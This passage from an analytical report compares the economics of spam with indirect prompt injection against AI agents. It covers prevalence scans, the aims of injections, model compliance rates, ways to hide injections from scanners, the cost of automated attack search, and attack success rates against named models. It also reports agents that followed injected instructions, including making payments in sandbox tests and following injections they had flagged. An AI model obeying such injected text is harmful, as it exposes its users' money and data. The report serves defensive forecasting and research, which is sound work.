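Free webmail gave spammers another way around the blacklists, since few mail servers could refuse everything from Hotmail or Gmail without losing legitimate mail. An account at a large provider came with the provider's good reputation, which raised both d and f. Providers responded by limiting how much each account could send and by adding CAPTCHAs to their sign-up pages. CAPTCHAs are puzzles, usually distorted letters, that people can solve and software is supposed to fail.

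Spammers paid people to solve CAPTCHAs. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues traced the solvers' wages through old job advertisements and bought solutions from eight services.

| Date | Price per 1,000 CAPTCHAs | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | up to $10 | wage |
| Mid-2008 | $1.50 | wage |
| Mid-2009 | $1 | wage |
| 2010 | $0.50–$0.75 | wage |
| 2010 | commonly $2, as low as $1 | charge to buyers |
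| 2012 | $0.70 | charge to buyers |

Wages fell by more than 90% in three years. By 2012, buyers paid less for a solution, including the service's profit, than workers had earned for one in 2009.

The price of solving CAPTCHAs fell because the work is unskilled and needs only an internet connection. Employers moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam, and the services undercut one another. In December 2009, one service told its workers that it was short of CAPTCHAs because rivals charged less, and it soon cut their pay from $1 to $0.75 per thousand. The cheap labour was still good enough, as seven of the eight services got 86% to 89% of their answers right and the median answer took 14 seconds.

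The CAPTCHA's effect on c depends on how many emails each account sends before the provider closes it. If an account lasts for 100 emails, a CAPTCHA adds $100 per million emails at the 2007 wage and $7 at the 2012 price (calculated here, ignoring wrong answers). Even $7 is more than Storm's pharmacy spam earned its sender per million, although email from a webmail account should sell more because more of it reaches the inbox. At 10,000 emails per account, the 2012 price adds only 7 cents per million. So the CAPTCHA became a weak defence by itself, but it could still reduce a spammer's profit when the provider closed accounts quickly.

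The price of solving CAPTCHAs later stopped falling. F5's *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver* found one service charging $0.75 per thousand for traditional CAPTCHAs and $2.99 per thousand for Google's harder reCAPTCHA.

Spammers also hijacked real people's accounts. A stolen account has a history of normal use and an address book full of people who trust its owner, so f and a both rise. But someone has to steal the password first, and the supply of stolen accounts is limited.

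### What shutdowns did to volume

Some defenders targeted the botnets' command servers. On 11 November 2008, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company, after a *Washington Post* investigation. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, and spam fell at once. Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blacklists, measured a drop of about 60% in delivery attempts, and Google (2009) measured 70%.

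The machines were still infected and needed only instructions to resume sending spam. McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, Telia, and the machines started sending again. Google reported that by January spam was up 156% from November. If that rise is measured from the low point, spam had returned to about 77% of its old level (calculated here). It was back to normal by about the end of March. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) confirms the recovery, although spam had fallen at least somewhat in 87% of the regions that sent it.

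Spamhaus saw reports that spam had fallen by anywhere from 5% to 90% after the McColo shutdown, and thought the low figures probably came from companies that counted spam only after their blacklists had removed some of it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports supporting evidence from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The spam caught by the provider's blacklists fell by a larger percentage than spam overall, and emails to nonexistent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. The shutdown removed a lot of spam that was easy to block anyway, so the drop in attempts overstates how much users benefited.

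| Shutdown | Immediate fall in spam | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | 60–70% | about four months |
| Real Host, August 2009 | 38% | a few days |
| Rustock, March 2011 | about a third | more than a year |

Spam fell after the takedown of Real Host, a Latvian provider believed to host the Cutwail botnet's command servers. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reports that volume recovered within days. Cutwail's operators may have learned from the earlier McColo shutdown to keep spare servers elsewhere.

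In March 2011, a team led by Microsoft shut down Rustock, a large botnet. Global spam volumes fell by 33.6% from 15 to 17 March, but another botnet, Bagle, had already become the most active (Symantec, *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%*, 2011). eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reports that spam fell from 52 billion emails a day to 33 billion within a week, but by only about 2% for March overall.

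The shutdown looks more effective over a longer period. CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) quotes the security company Commtouch, which counted about 150 billion spam emails a day just before the shutdown and 94 billion a day in early 2012. The decline can't all be due to Rustock, because SpamIt, the affiliate programme whose ledgers leaked, had closed the autumn before the shutdown. The remaining botnets could have replaced Rustock's capacity, but they probably had less to advertise.

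### Spam's share of email

In the late 1990s, spam made up roughly a tenth of the email arriving at large corporate networks. Brightmail, an early filtering company, still put the share below a tenth in 2001, but at half by the summer of 2003. MessageLabs, a filtering service that Symantec bought, reported 73.3% in February 2009 (InternetNews, *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating*) and 89% for 2010. Symantec's figure had fallen to 69% by 2012. The security company Kaspersky put the share between 45% and 49% every year from 2022 to 2025.

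These figures do not form a single series because each comes from a filter vendor counting the mail it handles, and the result depends on whether the vendor includes connections that its blacklists refuse. Volume estimates disagree even more; in March 2011, Commtouch's figure for daily spam was nearly three times Symantec's.

When spam is common, its share of email also understates changes in the amount of spam. The share has halved since 2010, from 89% to 45%, but the number of spam emails for every wanted one has fallen by about 90%, from about eight to 0.8 (calculated here). Similarly, removing a third of all spam when the share is 80% lowers the share only to 73%, which may be why some monthly figures hardly changed when Rustock was shut down.

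Spam volume grew before it fell. The head of one email security company told InternetNews that annual volume rose from 10 trillion messages in 2003 to 53 trillion in 2008, though another source in the same article saw no increase at that time. Krebs on Security (2013) plotted Symantec's data and found a later decline, from highs of 6 trillion messages a month to just below 1 trillion.

### Why better filters can raise volume first

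The growth to 2008 came while filters were improving, and the profit formula shows how the two can go together. A spammer with fixed costs F has to send at least

N = F ÷ (d × f × a × V − c)

emails to cover them. Suppose that fixed costs are $20,000 a month, that sending costs $3.33 per million emails, and that a million emails bring in $20 before filters improve. All the figures below are hypothetical.

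| Chance of passing the filter | Income per million | Emails needed each month |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $20.00 | 1.2 billion |
| Half | $10.00 | 3 billion |
| A quarter | $5.00 | 12 billion |
| A sixth | $3.33 | no number is enough |

Halving f makes the spammer send two and a half times as much, and halving it again raises the volume to ten times the original. At one-sixth of the original f, income only covers the cost of sending, so the spammer quits. Volume can therefore rise steeply just before it collapses.

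Spammers can respond to a better filter by sending more only if they have spare capacity. Botnets supplied that capacity after 2003, but they also made sending cheaper, which would have raised volume even without filters. The record doesn't show how much of the growth came from filters and how much from cheaper sending.

When sending more messages no longer helps, a spammer can stay in business only by raising the response rate *a* or the payoff *V*. This favours fewer and better-aimed messages, such as spear phishing, in which the attacker writes to one person using details of that person's life or work. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) cites an estimate from the email security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but leads to 66% of data breaches.

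### Spam written by language models

Language models have made both bulk and personalised messages cheaper to write. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study, conducted with Columbia University and the University of Chicago, of emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. The researchers trained detectors to recognise machine-written text and used emails from before ChatGPT's release to measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing. By April 2025 language models were writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee for a payment.

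The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more urgent in tone. Attackers also seemed to send reworded versions of the same email to see which worked best. Barracuda says the better writing "likely" helps emails get past filters. The study couldn't test this, because its sample contained only emails that Barracuda had already detected.

Laboratory tests suggest rewriting helps. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) found that Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint all did worse on phishing emails after a language model rephrased them. Teesside University reports a test of 63 phishing emails written by a version of GPT-4, in which Gmail let through 86% and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. But 63 emails are too few to resemble a bulk campaign, so the test is weak evidence about defences that react to volume.

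Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword spam that SpamAssassin had caught. With the technical headers left in, 9.4% of 1,135 reworded emails passed the filter, compared with 0.4% when the researchers only swapped suspicious words for milder ones. Their headline figure of 73.7% comes from 137 reworded emails from which they had first stripped most of the technical headers, and the stripping alone got 91% of the spam past the filter. The emails were about 20 years old and the filter had its default settings, so even the 9.4% may not apply to a modern provider.

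Rewording an email with a model cost 0.17 cents, or $1,700 per million emails. At Storm's earnings of about $4 per million emails, a spammer would have to send each version to more than 400 people to cover that cost (calculated here). Models have become cheaper since, but bulk spammers still have a reason to write a few versions and reuse them.

Personalised phishing emails cost more than generic ones but get more clicks. Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, and those written by a language model did no better than those written by people. When a model first searched the web for the recipient's email address and used what it found, the rate rose to 10.0%. Emails that people personalised by hand got clicks from 24.2%.

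Automatic personalisation cost about 3 cents per email, so each extra click cost about 49 cents. One in 376 visitors to Storm's copied pharmacy tried to buy, so if each attempted purchase earned $50, a click was worth about 13 cents (both calculated here). Personalising advertisements for pills would therefore lose money. It would be profitable for an attacker who expected to make more than 49 cents from each click, as someone stealing bank passwords or redirecting invoices might well do.

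*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), by contrast, found that fully automated emails did as well as those from human experts, with both succeeding 54% of the time. The paper estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. The difference between 10% and 54% shows how much success rates depend on the recipients and the experiment. The paper also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, as a filter. It classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and flagged no legitimate ones.

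### Regularities a forecaster can use

The cost of getting round a defence tends to fall once people sell that service to one another, as happened with CAPTCHA-solving labour. Software for solving CAPTCHAs was an exception. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to develop and was 30% accurate would have to be used about 65 million times before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs. Websites could change their puzzles long before then. One owner of a solving service who had tried such programs called them "a big waste of time".

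Motoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to which side has the harder job of recognising what the other produces. Spammers can keep producing new messages that defenders have to recognise, whereas with CAPTCHAs the website produces new puzzles that the attacker's program has to recognise. Defenders against prompt injection also have to do the recognising, so a forecaster should expect evasion to get cheaper unless they find a way to reverse the roles.

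Shutting down attackers' infrastructure reduces volume immediately, but they usually rebuild within days or months. Rustock is the exception, and it was shut down when the spam business had other troubles. A forecast should treat a shutdown as a temporary fall in volume unless demand for the attackers' services has also fallen.

Spam volume can rise or fall sharply when defences and costs change only a little, because spammers' margins are thin. Spam also declined unevenly after 2010. Cisco's *Spam Hits Three Year High Water Mark* reports that volume more than doubled by March 2014, from 50–100 billion emails a month to peaks above 200 billion. Cisco's totals are far below other companies', so they are useful only for showing the direction of change, but other organisations published similar graphs. A forecast that extended the previous three years' trend would have missed the rise.

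Attackers seem to adopt new writing tools first where they send the most messages, since they used them in 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise. However, the language model more than doubled the click rate for personalised emails and made no difference for generic ones. If attackers pursue profit, the share for business email compromise should therefore rise faster than the share for spam.

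## Counting the injection attempts made today

Cutwail's servers logged every email they tried to send, so researchers could count 1.7 trillion attempts from the logs. Nobody has a similar log for prompt injection. Researchers instead search copies of the public web for text that looks like instructions to a language model, discard false matches, and divide the number of remaining matches by the number of pages searched.

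Researchers usually count injection attempts on the web using Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages, according to Google, including blogs, forums and their comments. The archive leaves out most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X, because it skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, and it contains no private email. A count from it therefore covers part of pull delivery and none of push delivery.

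### Google's scan

Google published its scan in April 2026. A program first picked out pages containing well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Gemini, Google's language model, then classified each piece of text by its purpose and by whether it fitted the page around it. Finally, people checked the results. Phrase matching alone would not have been enough, because most matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles explaining prompt injection.

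Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an invisible request for assistants to change their tone. Some site owners asked assistants to include useful context when summarizing their page. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors, and one such prompt appeared to come from an automated marketing tool. Other owners wanted to keep AI away, and one lured visiting agents to a page that never finishes loading.

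Google labels injections malicious only if they try to steal or destroy data, and the ones it found were crude. Few tried to steal data, and the example Google shows is a site author's experiment. Security researchers had published working methods for stealing data in 2025, but Google did not see significant use of them. The destructive prompts told agents to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work.

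Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This figure is hard to use in an economic forecast. If "malicious" covers only theft and destruction, the count excludes businesses promoting themselves, which have a commercial motive, and includes vandals, who don't.

Google also gave the percentage without the counts. If malicious cases rose from 50 to 66, chance alone could explain the change, and the true trend could be anywhere from a 9% fall to a 91% rise. If they rose from 500 to 660, the range narrows to a rise of 17% to 48%. These are 95% ranges calculated for this report, assuming that cases are independent. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't mention correcting for that.

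Google bases its expectation of growth on the 32%, on the falling costs and rising benefits described earlier, and on hijacked AI systems becoming able to carry out an attacker's order reliably, which they often couldn't do before. The last two reasons would hold even if the 32% turned out to be noise.

### Eight pages in a million

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the kind of counts that Google left out. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million sites, about half of the October 2025 snapshot. They took phrases from earlier research and swapped in synonyms, such as "commands" for "instructions", to produce a list of 3,963 phrases to look for. Running a language model over a billion pages would have cost too much, so they used an algorithm that searches for all the phrases in a single pass.

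The search produced 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 remained after a review of where each phrase appeared and how the page used it. The rest came from tutorials, code samples, news stories and the like. The researchers accepted any match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends before a page, because such a phrase has no ordinary reason to be there.

The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million (calculated here). Cutwail tried to send that many emails in about a third of a second. But an email reaches one inbox, whereas a web page can stay up for years and reach every agent that visits. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would meet an injected one about every four months (calculated here). Real agents don't choose pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites.

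The page count also exaggerates how many people are doing this. All 9,676 pages belong to 285 sites, because an owner can put an injection on hundreds of pages by adding one line to a site's layout. Many of the injections also share wording. The researchers grouped prompts that differ only in details such as a name or a number into templates, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they confirmed. Five of the ten most common templates cover up to 3,368 pages but appear on no more than six sites (calculated here).

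The study's headline totals are higher: 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 sites. The extra cases come from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched these services for pages containing the phrases, so they have no total number of pages to divide by, and only the Common Crawl figures can give a prevalence. Half of the 2,042 sites carry the same template, an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, and at least 733 of the sites with that template were not among those confirmed in Common Crawl.

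### What the injections are for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the prompts by aim. Many prompts have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Injections | Share of all injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
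| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Improve someone's reputation or ranking | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but most of it consists of instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers. Site operators placed about 80% of all injections, and scrapers that copy web content are among the main targets. An owner who spoils a scraper's output is arguably defending the site, and makes no money from it either way.

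Only the last two aims in the table clearly offer a profit. Together they cover at most 1,267 pages, or about one per million even if all of them were in Common Crawl (calculated here). Most of that is promotion, with 1,040 injections praising a product or piece of content, 502 demanding positive reviews, and 48 promoting a job candidate. Only four injections try to extract secrets other than the AI system's own instructions. The study has no category for unauthorised payments, the nearest equivalent to a spam sale, although the prompts of unclear purpose could include a few attempts to obtain them.

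### What happened when models read them

To test whether these prompts work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them, each worded differently, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Every model received each page in four forms, which makes 5,200 trials. The researchers checked every answer by hand and found that the model had followed the injected instruction in 81 cases, or 1.6%.

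| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text is the riskiest form because it strips out the signs that a prompt was hidden. HTML keeps those signs, such as comment tags or a font size of zero. The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because many of those pages were too long for the model to process. Counting only the trials with a usable answer raises the HTML rate to 1.4% (calculated here), so page length explains little of the gap between HTML and plain text.

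Small models followed 8% of the plain-text injections, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two closed-source models followed 5 injections in 800 trials across all four forms, and flagged about a quarter of the injections. In six trials across the whole study, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

These are conversion rates per exposure for prompts that mostly weren't written to make money. An attacker who wants money will choose better wording than an order to print random numbers. For example, the restructuring email that OpenAI described worked half the time. The trials also tested only summarising, so they don't measure how often an agent with a payment tool would send money.

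Half of the injections in the study were in HTTP headers, which an agent doesn't receive if its software passes on only the text of the page, so the count of attempts includes many that could never reach some agents. If any of the 100 test prompts came from headers, the model could not have received them in the plain-text trials, and 3.9% is too low for the prompts that did reach it.

### What a phrase search finds and misses

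Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections directly replace the model's task instead of using subtler persuasion. That result was almost inevitable because they searched for variations on "ignore previous instructions". Such a search misses subtler injections, such as one that presents a payment as a normal step in installing software.

Attackers can also hide the phrases. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques seen on live websites. Some attackers replaced letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets or split a sentence between several parts of the page. Others used a script to assemble the prompt after the page had loaded, which defeats any scanner that reads only the original code. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed disguised prompts and prompts in other languages,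 and call their count a lower bound.

That's right for injections in general, but a phrase search is likely to miss profit-seeking attackers more often than pranksters. Scammers, unlike pranksters, have a reason to hide from scanners, because they lose their site once a security company blocks it. The true number of profitable attempts could be several times the one per million calculated above without changing the total much.

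Scans can also overcount because of false matches. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, points out that defenders explain attacks using the same phrases attackers use to make them. Unit 42's article opens with a note that AI agents should not follow the examples below. A careless scan would count that note because it is an instruction to language models on a public web page. In Common Crawl, 999 sites contained at least one of the phrases that Khodayari and colleagues searched for, but 714 of those sites had no real injection.

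### Cases from security companies

Unit 42, Forcepoint, Zscaler and Check Point have all published evidence of real attacks, and all four sell products meant to stop them. They can see attacks in their customers' traffic that a web archive misses. But they also choose which cases to publish, and they have an incentive to pick alarming ones because those are better advertising.

Unit 42's March 2026 article describes a page that sells "military glasses" and contains 24 injected prompts, each a different attempt to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system. In four of the article's other twelve cases, attackers tried to make an agent spend money: on a subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes and a transfer of $5,000.

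Unit 42 also reports the attackers' aims as percentages, led by irrelevant output at 28.6%, data destruction at 14.2% and getting past content moderation at 9.5%, but gives no totals. Those shares are very close to 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, so the sample could be that small, though a much larger one would also fit. The sample differs from Khodayari and colleagues', since Unit 42 found 37.8% of prompts in plainly visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues found that at least 87% were hidden.

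Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Sewani's ten cases came out in the same week as Google's scan. Two of the cases sought payments. Several others look more like jokes or self-promotion than crime, such as a blog with an instruction to write a poem about corn. Sewani classes one case as theft of an access key, but it also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking contests, so it may be part of a puzzle.

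Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* has the best evidence of an attempt to make money. The scam that used a fake Python module was meant to get agents to pay $3 for a developer licence, and ten GitHub repositories linked to similar sites. Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and 4 of the 26 models it tried made the payment, though the test involved no real money.

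It is unclear whether anyone has actually paid. SC Media reports that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but never the amount the site asked for. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because a payment of $1 to $5 is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit. The low price also means the scam needs many successes to earn much.

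The AI-generated summary of the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes these findings as attacks "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler demonstrated payments only in its sandbox. Estimates of spam revenue became inflated in much the same way before anyone had measured it.

Adding up the companies' cases would count two sites twice. The running-shoe site is on both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's, and the $5,000 site is on both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's. The three lists contain 37 web addresses in total, or 35 without the repeats (calculated here), and some of those belong to pranksters.

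### Hidden text in email and signs of a trade

Email is harder to count because only mail providers and their security contractors can search it. Check Point Research has described phishing emails that use indirect injection to get past AI-based filters, hiding the text in zero-size type or in the colour of the background. A company that counts every email with invisible text will report far more injections than one that looks for instructions to a model. The romance novel and the copied newsletter mentioned earlier, for example, were also hidden text meant for a filter, but they contained no instructions.

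Spam became cheap to send once specialists sold mailing lists, infected machines and sending capacity to one another. Sewani thinks shared wording on different sites suggests "organized tooling" for injection too. Khodayari and colleagues found similar repetition in a much larger sample, but no evidence of coordination. People copying a well-known phrase from a blog post would produce the same repetition just as easily.

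Zscaler's linked repositories are better evidence, since they show one operator reusing a method across ten sites. The layers of the attack are also numbered in the military-glasses page's code, which may mean the attacker was working from a kit or testing which layer succeeds. Neither case has a known seller or price. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a mature criminal market in AI tools, including phishing kits with a jailbroken language model built in, but those kits use the model to attack people. The free tools that Microsoft found for planting recommendations in AI assistants are closer to an injection trade, and their users were ordinary companies.

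### From a few months to a year

Forecasters usually want annual growth, and the measurements cover a few months. The conversion is

annual growth factor = (observed growth factor)^(12 ÷ months observed)

which assumes that growth continues at the same rate. The exponent magnifies any error. Google's 32% over three months becomes 1.32 to the fourth power, or about threefold a year. If the 32% was a rise from 50 cases to 66, the range due to chance runs from a 30% fall to a thirteenfold rise over the year (calculated here).

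The steepest published increase comes from Check Point, which found that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level.

| Measurement | Observed growth | Annual growth if it continued (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any injection, Khodayari and colleagues | at most 1.7-fold in 12 months | at most 1.7-fold |
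| Malicious cases, Google | 1.32-fold in 3 months | 3-fold |
| Long malicious prompts, Check Point, as March to May | 5-fold in 2 months | 15,625-fold |
| Long malicious prompts, Check Point, as "3 months" | 5-fold in 3 months | 625-fold |

The last two rows describe the same rise. March to May is two months if one month's figure is compared with the other's, but Check Point Research's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), a page promoting the report, calls it three. Using three months instead of two changes the annual result by a factor of 25.

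Neither result can be a forecast, because Check Point's figure is a share and can't exceed 100%. Check Point Research measured the percentage of prompts in its own monitoring data that its detector flagged, which was nearly 1% for long prompts in May. If that share had kept growing fivefold every two months, it would have reached about 5% in July, 25% in September and 125% in November, so the growth must have slowed before then.

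The share can also rise without attackers doing more. Long prompts often contain web pages and documents that an agent has fetched, so companies that start using agents change the mix of prompts that Check Point sees. An update to the detector could also raise the share. Check Point reasonably infers from the length of the prompts that indirect injection is behind the rise, but it did not count indirect injections separately. Its other evidence that attacks have become routine includes the 15,300 injections found by Khodayari and colleagues and Sewani's ten cases, so treating the three reports as independent would count the same attacks twice.

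The figure of 1.7 in the table comes from old copies of the injected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the 9,681 pages that Khodayari and colleagues looked up, 5,672 already carried an injection a year earlier. If those had been the only injected pages then, the number would have grown 1.7-fold by October 2025. But there must have been others that had since lost their injections, because owners remove them too. About a third of the injections in ordinary page code had disappeared by January 2026, often because a job advert or other listing had closed. Growth over the year to October 2025 was therefore below 1.7-fold, and the total may hardly have grown at all.

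Injections overall can grow slowly while malicious ones, a small part of the total, grow quickly. Google's measurement also covers a later period. A reasonable starting range for injections on the public web is anything from no growth to a tripling each year. The range for profit-seeking attacks should be wider, since nobody has measured their growth separately. Counting newly injected sites in a fixed list would narrow it, because a layout change on one large site would then add one case instead of several hundred.

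## Pricing an attack on an agent

An injection attacker's accounts look much like a spammer's, except that one planted page can reach many agents. Let e be the average number of exposures that one attempt buys. Then

profit = N × (e × a × V − c) − F

where a is the conversion rate per exposure, V is the payoff, c is the cost of making and placing one attempt, and F is the cost of finding an attack that works. There is at least some evidence for every term except e, which depends on what agents choose to read. The last step is therefore to work out how large e must be for the attacker to make money.

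### Finding an attack that works

Researchers who run automated tests on agents do roughly what an attacker would do, and some publish what they spend. In these tests, one model writes an injection, a copy of the target agent reads it during a simulated task, and the first model revises the text after each failure.

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind that keeps notes on what has worked and reuses them against models it has never attacked. It practised on 160 scenarios, with up to ten tries at each. The researchers put the cost at about $20, but that covers only the fees for the models under attack. The attacking model and its two helpers used another $127 of computing at list prices, which a flat-rate subscription covered. Without the subscription, the total would have been about $147, or 92 cents per scenario (calculated here).

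A better attacking model would cost more. Their model read about 78 million tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote 1.6 million. Anthropic's most capable public model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Without a discount for repeated input, the same work would cost about $690 at those prices (this report's calculation).

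*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful attacks on GPT-5.5 cost a mean of $8.64 and a median of $1.44, so a few hard scenarios accounted for most of the spending. These figures exclude failed searches, and only 11.3% of scenarios produced a successful attack within 800 tries. A failed search uses all 800 tries, so it presumably costs at least as much as the average successful one. On that assumption, an attacker who can't tell in advance which scenarios will work spends an average of at least $76 per successful attack. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, where attacks succeeded in 90% of scenarios, including failed searches raises the mean cost only from $2.68 to about $3 (both adjusted figures are calculated here). A successful attack on GPT-5.5 therefore cost about 25 times as much as one on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

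Weaker targets cost even less to attack. The 460 test runs on small models in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) cost 36 cents in total. In *AUTOPI*, by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), each try against an open-weight model took 0.6 seconds on one graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, 600 tries would take six minutes and cost about 30 cents. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because comparing four attack systems over hundreds of tries per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

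None of these sums includes wages, which were probably the largest cost of running the Storm botnet. They also leave out the work of building a realistic copy of the target, and of starting again when a vendor updates its model. A reasonable low value for F is $20, for someone with free software and a subscription. The middle and high values include labour costs, which are assumptions. The middle value is $1,000, with about $150 for model fees and the rest for a few days' work. The high value is $20,000, for a programmer who spends a couple of months on it.

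### Copying and placing it

Once an attack works, a model can write new versions of it very cheaply. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou et al., 2026) reports a cost of less than $0.0001 per sample, or under $100 per million. That covers writing the final text, but not the practice attacks the system learned from. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives a generation cost of $0.0223 for a test with forty starting attacks. If that is the total for all forty, a million would cost about $560, and if it is the cost of each, a million would cost $22,300.

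Sending a million emails cost between $3.33 and $500 at the prices on Spamdot.biz, so writing a new text for every attempt could easily cost more than sending it. Injection attackers therefore have the same reason as bulk spammers to write a few versions and reuse them, at least until defenders learn to recognise the copies.

The cost of placing an attempt depends mainly on the channel:

- Bulk email gives the low value for c, $3.33 per million. The price is about 15 years old and assumes that the attacker rents a whole botnet.
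- A comment, review or bug report on someone else's site costs only the account it comes from. Solving a hard CAPTCHA adds about 0.3 cents. Allowing for an email address and for accounts that the site closes, the middle value is 1 cent per post (an assumption).
- A website of the attacker's own gives the high value, $10, roughly a year's fee for an ordinary domain name (also an assumption). This leaves out hosting and the work of getting agents to find the site.

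### One try and many tries

Published success rates for prompt injection attacks on current agents range from 0% to more than 90%. Much of this variation comes from how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker changes the attack between tries.

| Model running the agent | Test | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic and partners | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
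| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic and partners | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AgentDojo | 4.1% | 6.2% after more than 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | BrowseSafe++ | 2.1% | 30.7% after up to 64 |
| GPT-5.5 | BrowseSafe++ | 0.5% | 65.2% after up to 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | BrowseSafe++ | 2.9% | 92.9% after up to 64 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentDojo | 10.4% | 84.1% after 41 |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's report on Opus 5, which TechFeed summarises. Anthropic developed the test with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. If the 15 tries had been independent, the rates after 15 would have been about 3% and 7% (calculated here). The actual rates are lower, presumably because some scenarios resist nearly all the attacks.

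The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also resisted every attack in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement on earlier models. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 a single try against Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time in one test, and that 200 tries raised this to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards around the model. But no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3% (calculated here), and an attacker who makes thousands of cheap attempts could profit at a much lower rate.

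Testing a model only on known attacks can also make it look safer than it is. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 web tasks, first with the original injection and then with versions revised after each failure. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate on the first try, but once the attack could be revised, it succeeded in nearly two-thirds of the tasks.

Haiku 5.5 held up far better in the test by Damianakis and Psounis, who used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The best attack systems went from breaking four of the 97 scenarios to breaking only six. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from 3% to 13% (calculated here), and a fairly small open-weight model wrote the attacks. Results also depend heavily on the test. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 65% of the BrowseSafe++ tasks after 64 tries, but in only 11.3% of Chen and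 colleagues' AgentDojo scenarios after 800.

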